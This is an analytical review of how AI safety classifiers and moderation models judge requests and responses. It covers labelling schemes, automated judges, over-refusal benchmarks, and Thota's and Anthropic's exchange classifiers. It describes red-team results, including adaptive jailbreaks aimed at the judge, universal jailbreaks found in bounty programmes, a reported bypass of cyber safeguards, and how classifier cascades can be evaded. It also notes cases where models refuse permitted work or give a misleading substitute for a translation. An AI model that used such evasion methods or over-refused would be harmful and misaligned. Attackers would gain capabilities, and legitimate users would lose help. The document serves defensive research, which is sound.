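*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) labels each question and its answer as a pair. Annotators checked each pair against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it was "risk-neutral" in all of them, meaning that it neither promoted harm nor led to it. A hostile question with a calming answer can therefore be marked safe. Ji and colleagues argue that filters that score each message separately reject too many questions and leave the user without an answer. A filter that judges the pair can discard a bad answer and have the model try again.

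Later in 2023, Inan and colleagues treated requests and responses as two separate tasks for the same model, reasoning that users mostly ask for information and models mostly provide it. In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the model suggests stealing one from a zoo. The request is safe, but the response counts as criminal planning. Their dataset has 13,997 exchanges, with 6,769 unsafe requests and 7,447 unsafe responses, so at least 678 safe requests received unsafe responses. The requests came from a collection of attempts to provoke harmful responses from a model, so the rate of such exchanges in ordinary use would be different.

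*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) added a third label for whether the model refused. It gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. A correct answer and a mistaken refusal to discuss violence are both harmless, so a label for harm can't tell them apart.

| Exchange | Request | Response | Refusal | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
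| Buying a tiger; the model suggests theft | Safe | Unsafe | No | Unsafe |
| Making a weapon at home; the model declines | Unsafe | Safe | Yes | Safe |
| Stopping a Python process; the model declines | Safe | Safe | Yes | Safe |

A pair label is the most direct guide to whether to deliver a response. Separate labels are more useful for diagnosing errors, since the mistake in the last row is visible only when we know that the request was safe and the response was a refusal. Ji and colleagues would record that mistake in their helpfulness ranking, which is separate from their harmlessness ranking.

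People find all these labels difficult to apply. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Rao and colleagues' three annotators scored 0.72 for refusal, 0.55 for harmful requests and 0.50 for harmful responses. Ji and colleagues report 81.68% raw agreement on whether a pair was safe, across 333,963 labels for 99,734 distinct pairs. About 55% of the labels were "unsafe", so if the figure is the average agreement between two annotators,

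chance agreement = 0.554² + 0.446² ≈ 0.506
corrected agreement = (0.817 − 0.506) ÷ (1 − 0.506) ≈ 0.63.

This is higher than both harm scores in *WildGuard*, but it doesn't show that pairs are easier to label, because Rao and colleagues deliberately included disguised requests.

Combining datasets that use different labelling schemes can also create errors. *CourtGuard* (2026) compares a sample of BeaverTails labels against a written policy. Most of the labels that changed did so because the original applied to the whole request-response pair or used different categories of harm. A developer who treated BeaverTails labels as judgements of the request alone would train a filter on many mislabelled examples.

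### Moderation models in 2026

Researchers still use WildGuard as a point of comparison. *PGuard* (2026), a November paper, tests it alongside Llama Guard 4 and several newer models, and *TRACE* (2026) gives a similar list. The main current models include:

| Model | Developer | What it judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | Requests and responses, with images |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Requests and responses, with a middle level called "controversial" |
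| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | Content, under a policy the developer supplies |
| YuFeng-XGuard | Alibaba | Requests and responses, under built-in or supplied categories |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | NVIDIA | Request, image and response together, with an optional supplied policy |
| Shieldstral | Mistral AI | A request, response, pair or image, under a written question |

The last two models largely merge the old schemes. The model in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) takes everything in one context but returns separate labels for the input and the response. On established text benchmarks, its average F1 score was 0.85 for requests and 0.83 for responses, slightly below Qwen3Guard's 0.89 and 0.86. On requests with images, it scored 0.81, while the best alternative scored 0.68. Its false alarms were mostly on forms and scanned documents, which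 can resemble private data.

*Shieldstral* (2026) turns every labelling scheme into a yes-or-no question about a piece of text, such as whether a response promotes violence or whether the model refused. The developer writes the question, and the model returns a score between 0 and 1. In *Introducing Shieldstral*, Mistral AI says it chose this design because the same content may be acceptable in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform. The model's average F1 score on text safety was 84.9%, measured on a different selection of benchmarks from NVIDIA's.

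### Translating, summarising and classifying harmful text

A moderator who can't read a hateful post in another language needs an accurate translation, including the slurs, to decide whether to remove it. A propagandist could use the same translation to reach new readers. The purpose of translating dangerous instructions matters less, because anyone who obtains the translation can follow them.

A user can have a text without being able to use it, so the fact that they supplied it doesn't settle such cases. A model gives them something new when it puts their disordered notes into a usable sequence or translates a weapons manual they can't read. OpenAI's case for permitting limited translation is stronger for a short passage than for a whole manual.

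Refusing whenever the supplied text is harmful also fails, because it would prevent moderation and research. *Harmful Suicide Content Detection* (2024) describes a benchmark for finding dangerous posts about suicide. When the researchers used a 2023 version of GPT-4 to translate the posts, it refused some of them and returned text unrelated to the original. Unrelated text is worse than an open refusal, because a person who can't read the original may not notice the error.

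It is more useful to ask what a reader can do with the response that they could not do with the original. The answer depends on both the task and the material:

| Task | Hateful post | Dangerous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Returns a label and spreads nothing | Returns a label and spreads nothing |
| Summarise | Reports the message, but may lose the wording that makes it hateful | Safe if it names the subject, unsafe if it keeps the working details |
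| Translate | Lets a moderator judge it, or a propagandist republish it | Lets new readers follow them |
| Correct or polish | Can make it more persuasive | Can make them work better |

Moderation can justify a full translation of a hateful post, because the moderator may need the exact words and a softened version could make a post that breaks the rules look acceptable. It usually doesn't justify a full translation of a weapons guide, since the moderator only needs to know what the guide is and a summary without the technical details is enough. A provider still has to decide whether to believe a user who claims to be a moderator, which is easier if a moderation company has its own account and policy.

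Chu and colleagues tested how models handle tasks that transform existing text, using 1,357 harmful texts in ten categories. Models were more likely to produce harmful responses when a task relied heavily on the supplied text. The researchers argue that models should be much stricter. They also point to prosecutions over translations of extremist material, which show that a translator can be legally responsible for someone else's words.

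### How far automated judges agree

Developers increasingly use language models to make these judgements. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six such judges agree, using 300 requests for automated decisions or advice in regulated fields, such as assessing a person for a credit card, and 56 about violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. GPT-4o-mini answered all of them, and the researchers translated the exchanges from English into five other languages. The judges rated each request as benign, dual-use (possibly harmful) or malicious, and answered six yes-or-no questions about each response.

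They measured agreement on responses with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when judges agree no more often than chance. In English, the results were:

| | Regulated advice and decisions | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Requests rated benign, by judge | 13% to 81% | 0% to 7% |
| Same verdict on response safety | 73.8% | 92.0% |
| Alpha for response safety | −0.04 | 0.60 |
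| Alpha for refusal | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The study gives no agreement coefficient for request intent, but the judges differed widely. They all saw the same advice requests, and the share each judge rated malicious ranged from about 1% to 29%.

The judges' raw agreement on the safety of advice was 73.8%, but judges who label nearly everything safe will often agree by chance. Much of the disagreement came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which labelled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it. This was a defensible reading, because the researchers' instructions listed advice in regulated fields as potentially unsafe. The near-zero alpha may therefore reflect an unclear policy as much as poor judgement. GPT-4o-mini, which had written the responses, gave the same safety verdict on all the advice in every language.

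The better result on violence is also less impressive than it looks, because most of those responses were refusals or standard disclaimers, which are easy to recognise as safe. The study had no human labels, so even perfect agreement would not have shown that the judges were right.

Translation alone could change a judge's verdict. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated an English credit-score estimate safe, then rated its Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked an explanation or disclaimer. On the violence set, each judge's safety verdicts across the six languages had an alpha between 0.37 and 0.80. A developer who relies on one of these judges to check translations should test it in each language.

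### Training classifiers to state the intent

*Paved with True Intents* trains classifiers that state the intent behind a request. For the training data, annotators wrote 1,724 descriptions of intent for 1,275 difficult requests from WildGuard's data. The researchers chose requests that an earlier classifier had given a probability of harm between 35% and 65%. The annotators' safety labels matched the original ones for only 72% of these requests, so some of the errors attributed to classifiers on such requests may be disagreements about the correct label.

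The most successful training method rewarded a model with the product of four scores:

reward = format × correct label × suitable length × faithful intent.

A wrong label makes the whole reward zero, however good the description of intent. The average F1 scores on five outside benchmarks were:

| Classifier | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 0.749 |
| Trained to copy the annotators' intents and labels | 0.792 |
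| States an intent, rewarded for format and label only | 0.818 |
| States an intent, rewarded for all four scores | 0.836 |
| GPT-5.4, without special training | 0.815 |

Comparing the third and fourth rows isolates the effect of rewarding an accurate intent, since both classifiers had to state one. The gain is a modest 0.018. Scores rose on three benchmarks, including one drawn from real conversations, and fell on the other two. The model that graded the intents agreed with a human expert on only 74% of a sample of 100.

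In a few cases, the simpler classifier correctly stated that a request's intent was harmless but still called the request harmful, apparently because of alarming words. Across three sets of errors by that classifier, about 30% remained after every improved method, and many of these involved dual-use requests or disguised aims. The classifiers read only the request, so they could not check whether a summary for a moderator had kept the dangerous details.

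### Judging the output instead

The training method that Yuan and colleagues used for GPT-5, *safe-completions*, gives each response a reward of

r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. Clear explanations and safer alternatives count as help, so a constructive refusal can earn a good reward. With some invented scores:

| Response | h | s | r |
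|---|---|---|---|
| Complete but dangerous answer | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General answer without dangerous details | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| More detailed answer with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

Multiplying the scores can favour a small violation if it makes the response helpful enough, as the last row shows, even though the stated goal is strict compliance with the policy. How strict the method is therefore depends on how heavily the safety score penalises minor violations.

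The researchers compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, and also compared GPT-5 with the older o3. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged responses to 2,000 real requests related to illicit behaviour:

| Comparison | Responses rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Same model: safe-completions / refusal training | 90% / 87% | 53% / 30% |
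| GPT-5 / o3 | 90% / 85% | 56% / 32% |

The first comparison is better evidence for the method than the comparison of GPT-5 with o3, because those two models differ in many other ways. The first comparison shows a large gain in helpfulness and little change in safety. Automated grading of the same pair of models found safer answers to dual-use requests but a slight decline in safety on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour. The researchers attribute this decline to less severe failures.

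GPT-5's failures were also milder than o3's. On 620 requests related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This supports OpenAI's argument that a wrong guess about intent matters less under this method.

A judge that reads only the output lacks context, such as the fact that a moderator asked for a translation of hate speech. This is a strong objection to response-only filters but a weaker one to safe-completions, because both of OpenAI's reward scores use the request as well as the final response. The term "output-centric" therefore describes the emphasis of the training, not everything it takes into account.

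A harder problem for safe-completions is that a partial answer is sometimes the wrong compromise. Uppaal and colleagues found that general answers to ambiguous requests could still be unsafe. A general answer is also of little use to a moderator who needs the exact wording of a post. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a more cautious approach, which keeps the refusal but steers the model to explain it and offer constructive alternatives. This would suit a request for weapons instructions better than a request to translate hate speech for review.

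### Over-refusal

A model *over-refuses* when it turns down a request it could safely answer. XSTest, a 2024 test suite by Röttger and colleagues, checks for this with harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones. Rao and colleagues list its ten types of request, which include words with two meanings, figurative language, definitions, historical events and questions about the privacy of fictional characters. OR-Bench, a larger 2025 benchmark by Cui and colleagues, measures the same problem.

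In *Omni-UBench* (2026), a comparison of moderation models, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 80.3 for safety but only 34.5 for utility, because it labelled many harmless inputs as harmful.

The classifier trained with all four rewards in *Paved with True Intents* had an F1 score of 0.958 on XSTest, compared with 0.945 for WildGuard and 0.836 for Llama Guard 4. F1 scores do not measure how many harmless requests each classifier would block.

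XSTest's harmless requests contain alarming words or subjects but no harmful material, so a careful reader can recognise them as safe from the request alone. A moderator's request to translate a hateful post contains real hate speech, so a model could do very well on XSTest and still refuse the moderator. Measuring that kind of over-refusal would require harmful source texts, legitimate tasks, and a policy that specifies which details the response may keep.

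## Tests of defences that read request and response together

A defence that reads both the request and the response should refuse fewer moderators and trainers, because the request can explain an alarming response. It should also catch harm that only one of the two reveals. Two research groups have tested this at length. Thota and colleagues had three language models check each finished response before delivery, and measured how many labelled cases the models judged correctly. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic checked responses as the model wrote them, and paid people to attack the system.

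### Two analysts and a judge

Thota and colleagues give each of their three models a role and written instructions. All three receive both the request and the response.

1. A *Safety Analyst* looks for harm in the response, while a *Task Analyst* looks for bad intent in the request. In this round, neither receives the other's assessment.
2. Each analyst reads the other's assessment and may revise its own.
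3. A *Judge* reads both rounds and decides whether to deliver the response.

Under the Judge's instructions for the usual disagreements, serious, usable harm in the response outweighs an innocent type of task, such as translation, and a clearly legitimate purpose outweighs alarming wording that would not help anyone do harm. The Judge receives the analysts' reasons as well as their verdicts. Two yes-or-no verdicts alone cannot distinguish exchange A, a training request answered with warning signs, from exchange D, a stated bomb plan answered with a school formula.

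Keeping the analysts apart in the first round should stop a plausible request from softening the assessment of harm, but the paper is inconsistent about whether they were kept apart. Under its printed instructions, the Task Analyst must evaluate the Safety Analyst's analysis, and in the sample conversation it does so at the start of its first turn. Either the printed material differs from the system that Thota and colleagues tested, or the first round was less independent than they describe.

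### What the second text added

The main tests used Google's Gemini 3 Flash in all three roles and covered 18 dataset settings: five for jailbreaks, four for prompt injection, one for phishing, three for cyber misuse and five for harmful content. The F1 score averaged 0.952 over the five categories, compared with 0.898 for the strongest existing defence that Thota and colleagues considered applicable to each dataset.

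To measure how much of this came from reading both texts, they repeated the tests with one text hidden from all three models:

| Category | Request only | Response only | Both | Gain over the better single text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 0.846 | 0.811 | 0.934 | 0.088 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.912 | 0.887 | 0.961 | 0.049 |
| Cyber misuse | 0.821 | 0.889 | 0.927 | 0.038 |
| Harmful content | 0.901 | 0.926 | 0.958 | 0.032 |
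| Phishing | 0.956 | 0.944 | 0.981 | 0.025 |

Reading both the request and the response gave the best result in every category. The request was more informative for jailbreaks, injection and phishing, and the response for cyber misuse and harmful content. A developer who could filter only one of them would therefore need to know which kind of misuse to expect.

Adding the response helped least for phishing, where reading the request alone already scored 0.956. Saha Roy and colleagues' request classifier scored 0.958 on the same data. A filter can probably do well on this data by recognising the topic, because the data contains few cases where the response would settle whether a training request was safe.

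Thota and colleagues also tested a single Gemini 3 Flash model that read the request and response, considered intent and harm, and reasoned before deciding. They report an average F1 of 0.872, although their figures for the separate datasets average 0.879. In every category, the better of the two versions in the table that read only one text beat this single model. For cyber misuse, three models that read only the response scored 0.889, while the single model that read both texts scored 0.856. How a defence combines the evidence therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether it has both texts.

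The choice of model mattered less. With Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, in all three roles, the system's average F1 was 0.918, higher than the much newer Gemini 3 Flash achieved alone. This result would help developers with small budgets, but it is surprising enough that another group should repeat the test.

### Rules for combining the verdicts

A developer could replace the Judge with a fixed rule, such as blocking whenever either analyst objects or only when both do. Thota and colleagues tested these rules on equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases. The last two columns apply their results to an invented week in which an application receives 10,000 requests on sensitive subjects, 100 of them harmful:

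| Rule | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful exchanges caught, of 100 | Legitimate exchanges blocked, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block if either analyst objects | 0.941 | 0.221 | 94 | 2,188 |
| Block only if both object | 0.704 | 0.042 | 70 | 416 |
| One model with reasoning | 0.841 | 0.116 | 84 | 1,148 |
| Two rounds and a Judge | 0.918 | 0.062 | 92 | 614 |

For the full system, the calculation is:

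0.918 × 100 ≈ 92 harmful exchanges caught
0.062 × 9,900 ≈ 614 legitimate exchanges blocked
92 ÷ (92 + 614) ≈ 13% of blocked exchanges harmful

In the paper's test, 93.6% of blocked exchanges were harmful because half of all the cases were harmful. In the hypothetical week, about seven in eight blocks would stop someone with a legitimate purpose.

The full system is the best of the four for most purposes. Compared with blocking only when both analysts object, it catches more than 20 extra harmful exchanges and blocks about 200 extra legitimate ones. Blocking when either analyst objects would catch about two more harmful exchanges than the full system, but would block nearly 1,600 more legitimate ones. The extra blocking could be worthwhile if a single miss might kill many people, but it would ruin a tool for security researchers.

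The 6.2% false positive rate matches the system's average on three sets of harmless but risky-sounding requests: 6.6% on OR-Bench, 5.4% on XSTest and 6.5% on the harmless part of WildJailbreak, a jailbreak collection. It is therefore not an estimate of the rate on ordinary traffic. Thota and colleagues give no separate results for translating or summarising harmful text, although they designed their task types partly to prevent false alarms on such tasks.

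The exact sizes of these differences are doubtful. A recall of 0.918 means that the full system missed 8.2% of unsafe cases, but elsewhere the paper gives the system's attack success rate as 4.1%, beside the same F1 score of 0.927. Using 4.1% in the example would raise the number of harmful exchanges caught from 92 to 96 and leave the 614 unchanged.

The results for the fixed rules also conflict with the results for the analysts alone. A rule that blocks only when both analysts object lets through everything that either one lets through, so it can never miss fewer attacks than either analyst alone. But in the test with attackers who knew the design, this rule missed 24.1% of attacks, while the Task Analyst alone missed 28.6%. The analysts must have given different verdicts in different runs, perhaps because they shared their outputs in one run and not in the other. The ranking of the rules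 is plausible, since blocking when either analyst objects should always catch more attacks and block more overall, but small differences between the rules mean little.

### Attackers who know the design

A defence can do well on existing test requests because the people who wrote them did not know about it. Thota and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-5 Mini, reword 8,413 unsafe requests as an attacker might if they knew that the system has two analysts and a Judge but could not read their instructions. A separate model checked that each new version kept the original harmful goal. Two people reviewed 1,000 of the versions, and the checking model agreed with their final labels 91.7% of the time.

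| | Ordinary unsafe requests | Attacker knows the design | Attacker also targets the Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with reasoning | 12.8% | 21.9% | 24.1% |
| Two rounds and a Judge | 4.1% | 7.3% | 8.9% |

The full system still did better than the single model, and its attack success rate stayed below 10% even when the requests targeted the Judge. Its rate rose by 3.2 percentage points, compared with 9.1 for the single model, which supports Thota and colleagues' conclusion that it "degrades more gracefully". In proportion, however, the full system's rate rose slightly more, by 78% compared with 71%. Knowing the design therefore helped attackers about equally against both defences, and the full system did better because it started from a lower rate.

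These attackers were also much weaker than real ones. Each request was reworded once, without any feedback from the defence, whereas a person can read a refusal and try again. If ten attempts each had an independent 7.3% chance of success, at least one would succeed 53% of the time. Attempts at the same goal are not independent, so the true figure could be lower, or higher if the attacker learns from each refusal.

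The rates also depend on the model that answered the requests, which the paper does not name. An adaptive attack counted as a success only if this model produced something harmful and the defence then allowed it, so a model that refused many of the reworded requests would have made the defence look stronger.

### Sample sizes and rival defences

Thota and colleagues write that they drew 8,000 cases from each dataset, half safe and half unsafe, but several of the datasets are far too small. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, StrongReject has 313 requests, AdvBench has 520 and Do-Not-Answer has 939. Even the phishing collection has only 3,364 phishing requests, when an equal split would need 4,000. AdvBench and StrongReject also contain only harmful requests, so their safe halves must have come from somewhere else, and F1 depends on how difficult those safe cases were.

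The size of the test with informed attackers supports this reading. The plan was to take up to 500 unsafe requests from each setting, or all of them where there were fewer:

16 × 500 + 100 (JailbreakBench) + 313 (StrongReject) = 8,413

This is exactly the number in the paper. But the paper reports a 6.5% attack success rate on JailbreakBench in that test, which is impossible with one response to each of 100 requests. Thota and colleagues may have averaged several runs or used several responses to each request, but they don't describe doing either. They also report no margins of error.

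Many of these datasets label only requests, and the researchers used commercial models to generate candidate responses. If a model refuses a harmful request, the exchange is safe, and a defence that judges the request and response together should deliver the refusal. A test that kept the request's label would count this correct decision as a missed attack and give a higher score to a defence that blocked the refusal. The paper does not explain how the researchers labelled such exchanges.

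Not all the rival defences were strong. For cyber misuse, Thota and colleagues found no existing defence that judged whole exchanges, so they used their own single model with reasoning as the baseline. For harmful content, they compared their system with moderation models such as WildGuard and ShieldGemma, which date from 2024 and have at most nine billion parameters. Newer moderation models might have narrowed the gap. The comparisons in which every version used Gemini 3 Flash are therefore better evidence for the design than the gain from 0.898 to 0.952.

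The system missed 4.9% of unsafe cases in MoCHA's multi-turn coding conversations. But it has no memory between sessions, so it would treat parts of an attack sent in separate chats as unrelated.

The full system took 2.81 seconds and 1,740 tokens per case, compared with 1.43 seconds and 920 tokens for the single model with reasoning. Thota and colleagues suggest using the system only for uncertain or high-risk exchanges picked out by a filter that needs less computation.

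### Checking a response as the model writes it

Anthropic's system uses a filter that takes little compute, followed by a better one. It grew out of *Constitutional Classifiers*, which Anthropic introduced in 2025. The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language about what a model may and may not help with. Language models use it to generate examples of permitted and forbidden exchanges, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on those examples.

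The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers had one classifier for requests and another for responses. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Further testing showed that separate classifiers could miss harm that was clear only when the request and response were read together.

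Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the request and then checks each new batch of tokens in the context of everything before it. If its score crosses a threshold, the system stops the response. The servers reuse earlier computation instead of starting again with each batch, which limits the computation needed for repeated checks.

The user can therefore read the answer as it appears, without waiting for a final check. But nobody can take back text the user has already read, so a classifier that recognises a harmful answer only at the last paragraph may have stopped very little of it.

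The first exchange classifier needed no special training. Cunningham and colleagues took the kind of classifier they already used for requests and gave it the responses too.

### A cheap check for everything, a costly one for the rest

Running a capable classifier on every batch of every response takes a lot of compute. The first exchange classifier used 50% more than the two separate classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this with a *cascade*, in which a small classifier reads all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying anyone, because each alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

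In the first cascade, the small classifier cost about a third as much per exchange as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. Taking the large classifier's cost per exchange as 1, the average cost was

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43,

of which the small classifier accounted for 77%. Any further saving had to come mainly from the first stage.

The final system therefore replaces the small classifier with a *linear probe*. While a language model writes, it computes lists of numbers called activations for every token. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score for harm. Since the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. In the paper's example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

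When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose, with invented scores, that the probe gives +2 (probably harmful) and the classifier −3 (probably harmless). The final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, so with a threshold of zero the response would continue. On saved attacks, the errors of the probe and the classifier were more independent of each other than those of two separate classifiers, which explains why combining them worked well. However, if the probe misses a harmful exchange, the classifier never runs and so cannot correct the mistake.

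This system uses the model's activations, which only the company that runs the model can read. A developer who rents a model through an interface therefore couldn't adopt it, but could adopt Thota and colleagues' system today.

### Learning from one label per exchange

A classifier that checks a response as it is being written must score every token, but its training examples have only one label for the whole exchange. This makes it hard to learn how to score a harmless opening. For example, two exchanges might begin with the same ordinary chemistry question and the same introductory sentences, but one stays harmless while the other goes on to describe a weapon. Every token in the second exchange is labelled "harmful", including the harmless ones at the start.

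Let p be the probability of harm that the classifier assigns during the shared opening. Standard training penalises it by −ln(1 − p) in the harmless exchange and by −ln p in the harmful one. If both kinds are equally common, the average penalty is

−½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = 0.5. The classifier would learn to treat a harmless introduction as a coin toss, and in use it would either raise constant alarms or need a threshold so high that it missed real harm.

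Cunningham and colleagues solved this for the probe by giving some tokens more weight than others. If z_t is the score at token t, its weight in training is

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) ÷ (sum of exp(z_s / τ) over all tokens s),

where τ sets how strongly the weight concentrates on high scores. They used τ = 1. Take a harmful exchange with just two points, scored −2 in the opening and +3 in the dangerous passage. Since exp(−2) ≈ 0.14 and exp(3) ≈ 20.1, the opening gets about 0.7% of the weight. The probe can call it harmless at almost no penalty, as long as it recognises the dangerous passage.

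In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts most of the weight on any point where the probe is confidently wrong. This penalty suits the task because a single false alarm during use can cut off the rest of an answer. The training also averages scores over 16 tokens at a time, so one odd word cannot raise an alarm by itself. With both changes, the probe let through fewer saved attacks than with either change alone.

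Attacks had a success rate of around 1.4% against the best probe in a test on about 7,000 exchanges saved from earlier attacks. This was close to the rate against the Haiku classifier, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the 1.4% may be too low, because they counted an attack as stopped if an alarm came at any point in the response, even after the harmful part.

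### What paid attackers found

The main test of each system used human attackers instead of saved attacks. Anthropic offered rewards of up to $25,000–$35,000 for a method that made a protected model answer eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues call a method a *high-risk vulnerability* if it produced answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

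| System | Model protected | Serious weaknesses | Queries | Weaknesses per 100,000 queries | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 150 |
| First cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 28 |
| Final system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 3.5 |

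The saving in cost is beyond doubt. Anthropic puts the final system's addition to the cost of running a model at roughly 1%. The improvement in security is less certain, because it depends on so few discoveries. If the exchange classifier had been exactly as weak as the separate classifiers, each of the 15 weaknesses in the first two rows would have had a chance of

226,000 ÷ (695,000 + 226,000) ≈ 0.245

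of turning up in the exchange classifier's test. Two or fewer would then have done so about one time in four. For the final system, a result at least as good as one weakness in 198,000 queries would have occurred about one time in seven. Even these figures treat every query as an equal and separate chance of discovery, although one skilled person may send thousands of queries in pursuit of a single idea.

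The systems also protected different models, though Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifier matters much more than the model behind it. The old response classifier was a smaller model than its replacement, so some of the improvement may come from using a more capable classifier rather than from reading both texts. For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced half of the questions and changed the rewards to favour methods that worked on all eight questions.

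The time needed to find a weakness supports the same conclusion as the counts. Testers found four methods that worked on all eight questions against the separate classifiers, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimates. They found one such method against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. Nobody in the reward programme found one against either cascade, despite about 1,736 hours of attempts on the final system. Experts outside the programme did break the first cascade on all eight questions, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. A report that no universal jailbreak was found therefore shows only that particular people did not find one in the time they had, even if that time was long.

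A successful attack may also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, while applying two methods that evaded the older classifiers. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one method and 32.3% with the other. A defence can thus reduce harm even when it fails, by forcing attackers to use awkward forms of request, but the gap between the two scores suggests that better methods would reduce the model's capability less.

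Cunningham and colleagues report that some failures also came from bugs in their infrastructure, which could work as jailbreaks because even a perfect classifier cannot stop an exchange that never reaches it.

### The refusal rate

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the final system in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries and passed about 5.5% to the second stage.

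Anthropic's summary presents the final system's refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. In the paper, Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the separate classifiers refused 0.073% of live traffic, so the final system refused only about a third less. The plain exchange classifier and the first cascade refused even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%. These figures come from different models and periods, so they do not prove that the probe increased refusals, but they are not evidence that it reduced them either.

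The summary also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that were refused. Some of those refusals were presumably correct.

### Use in cyber safeguards

The 2026 paper tested only questions about weapons of mass destruction, where a provider can refuse whole areas of detail with little loss to most users. Cyber security is harder because defenders and attackers need much of the same help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes cyber safeguards modelled on the same design. A probe screens all traffic, then the probe and a trained classifier together decide whether to block the conversation.

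Anthropic tested these safeguards on ExploitBench, in which an agent tries to build working attacks on known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs (99.3%). The flag came after 27 turns on average, so an agent could do a good deal of preparatory work first. The benchmark's purpose is also stated openly, so this result shows that the classifiers recognise plain cases but gives little evidence of how well they catch attackers who hide their aims. Anthropic concludes from separate robustness tests that breaking the safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible.

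A block has a milder effect here than in the earlier system. The Hacker News (2026) reports that when a classifier fires, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5, and the user is notified. An honest programmer who triggers a false alarm therefore still gets an answer, though a worse one.

Anthropic's cyber classifiers raised many false alarms by design. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign, and intends to block the first two groups. It also blocks many low-risk dual use requests and some benign ones as a *safety margin*, to make harmful requests less likely to get through. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The classifiers do not cover fraud and scams without malware, so other safeguards must handle a phishing email written to steal a password.

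The trade-off became public within days of the launch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how researchers at Amazon reported a way to make the model find software flaws despite the classifiers. On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for all users. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, but still trained a new classifier. The new version blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

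A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK said that terms central to routine defensive work often triggered the switch to the older model. Anthropic's guidance on reverse engineering malware, one of the standard benign-sensitive requests, has been inconsistent. In July, the company listed it among the benign uses that its classifiers should allow, but a later help page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, warns that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis for users without verified access. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1, a later version, launched with fewer false positives than Fable 5, and that the company has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

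Refusal rates for these defences depend heavily on such choices. The final system in the January paper refused 0.05% of queries. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it accepted many false positives on biology questions at launch because misuse in that field could be catastrophic.

### Why the two sets of results cannot be ranked

Thota and colleagues' system missed 7.3% of unsafe cases in attacks by people who knew its design, while Anthropic's testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 queries. These figures can't be compared directly, because the 198,000 queries include first drafts and failed variations, and the one weakness is a method that worked on most of the eight questions. Once someone has found such a method, it may work nearly every time they use it.

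The tests also differ in what they count as a failure of the defence. Anthropic counted only attacks that drew detailed answers to at least six questions about weapons. Thota and colleagues counted any unsafe exchange that their system delivered, in categories such as insults, scam emails and malicious code. A partial answer to a single question could therefore count as a failure in their test but not in Anthropic's.

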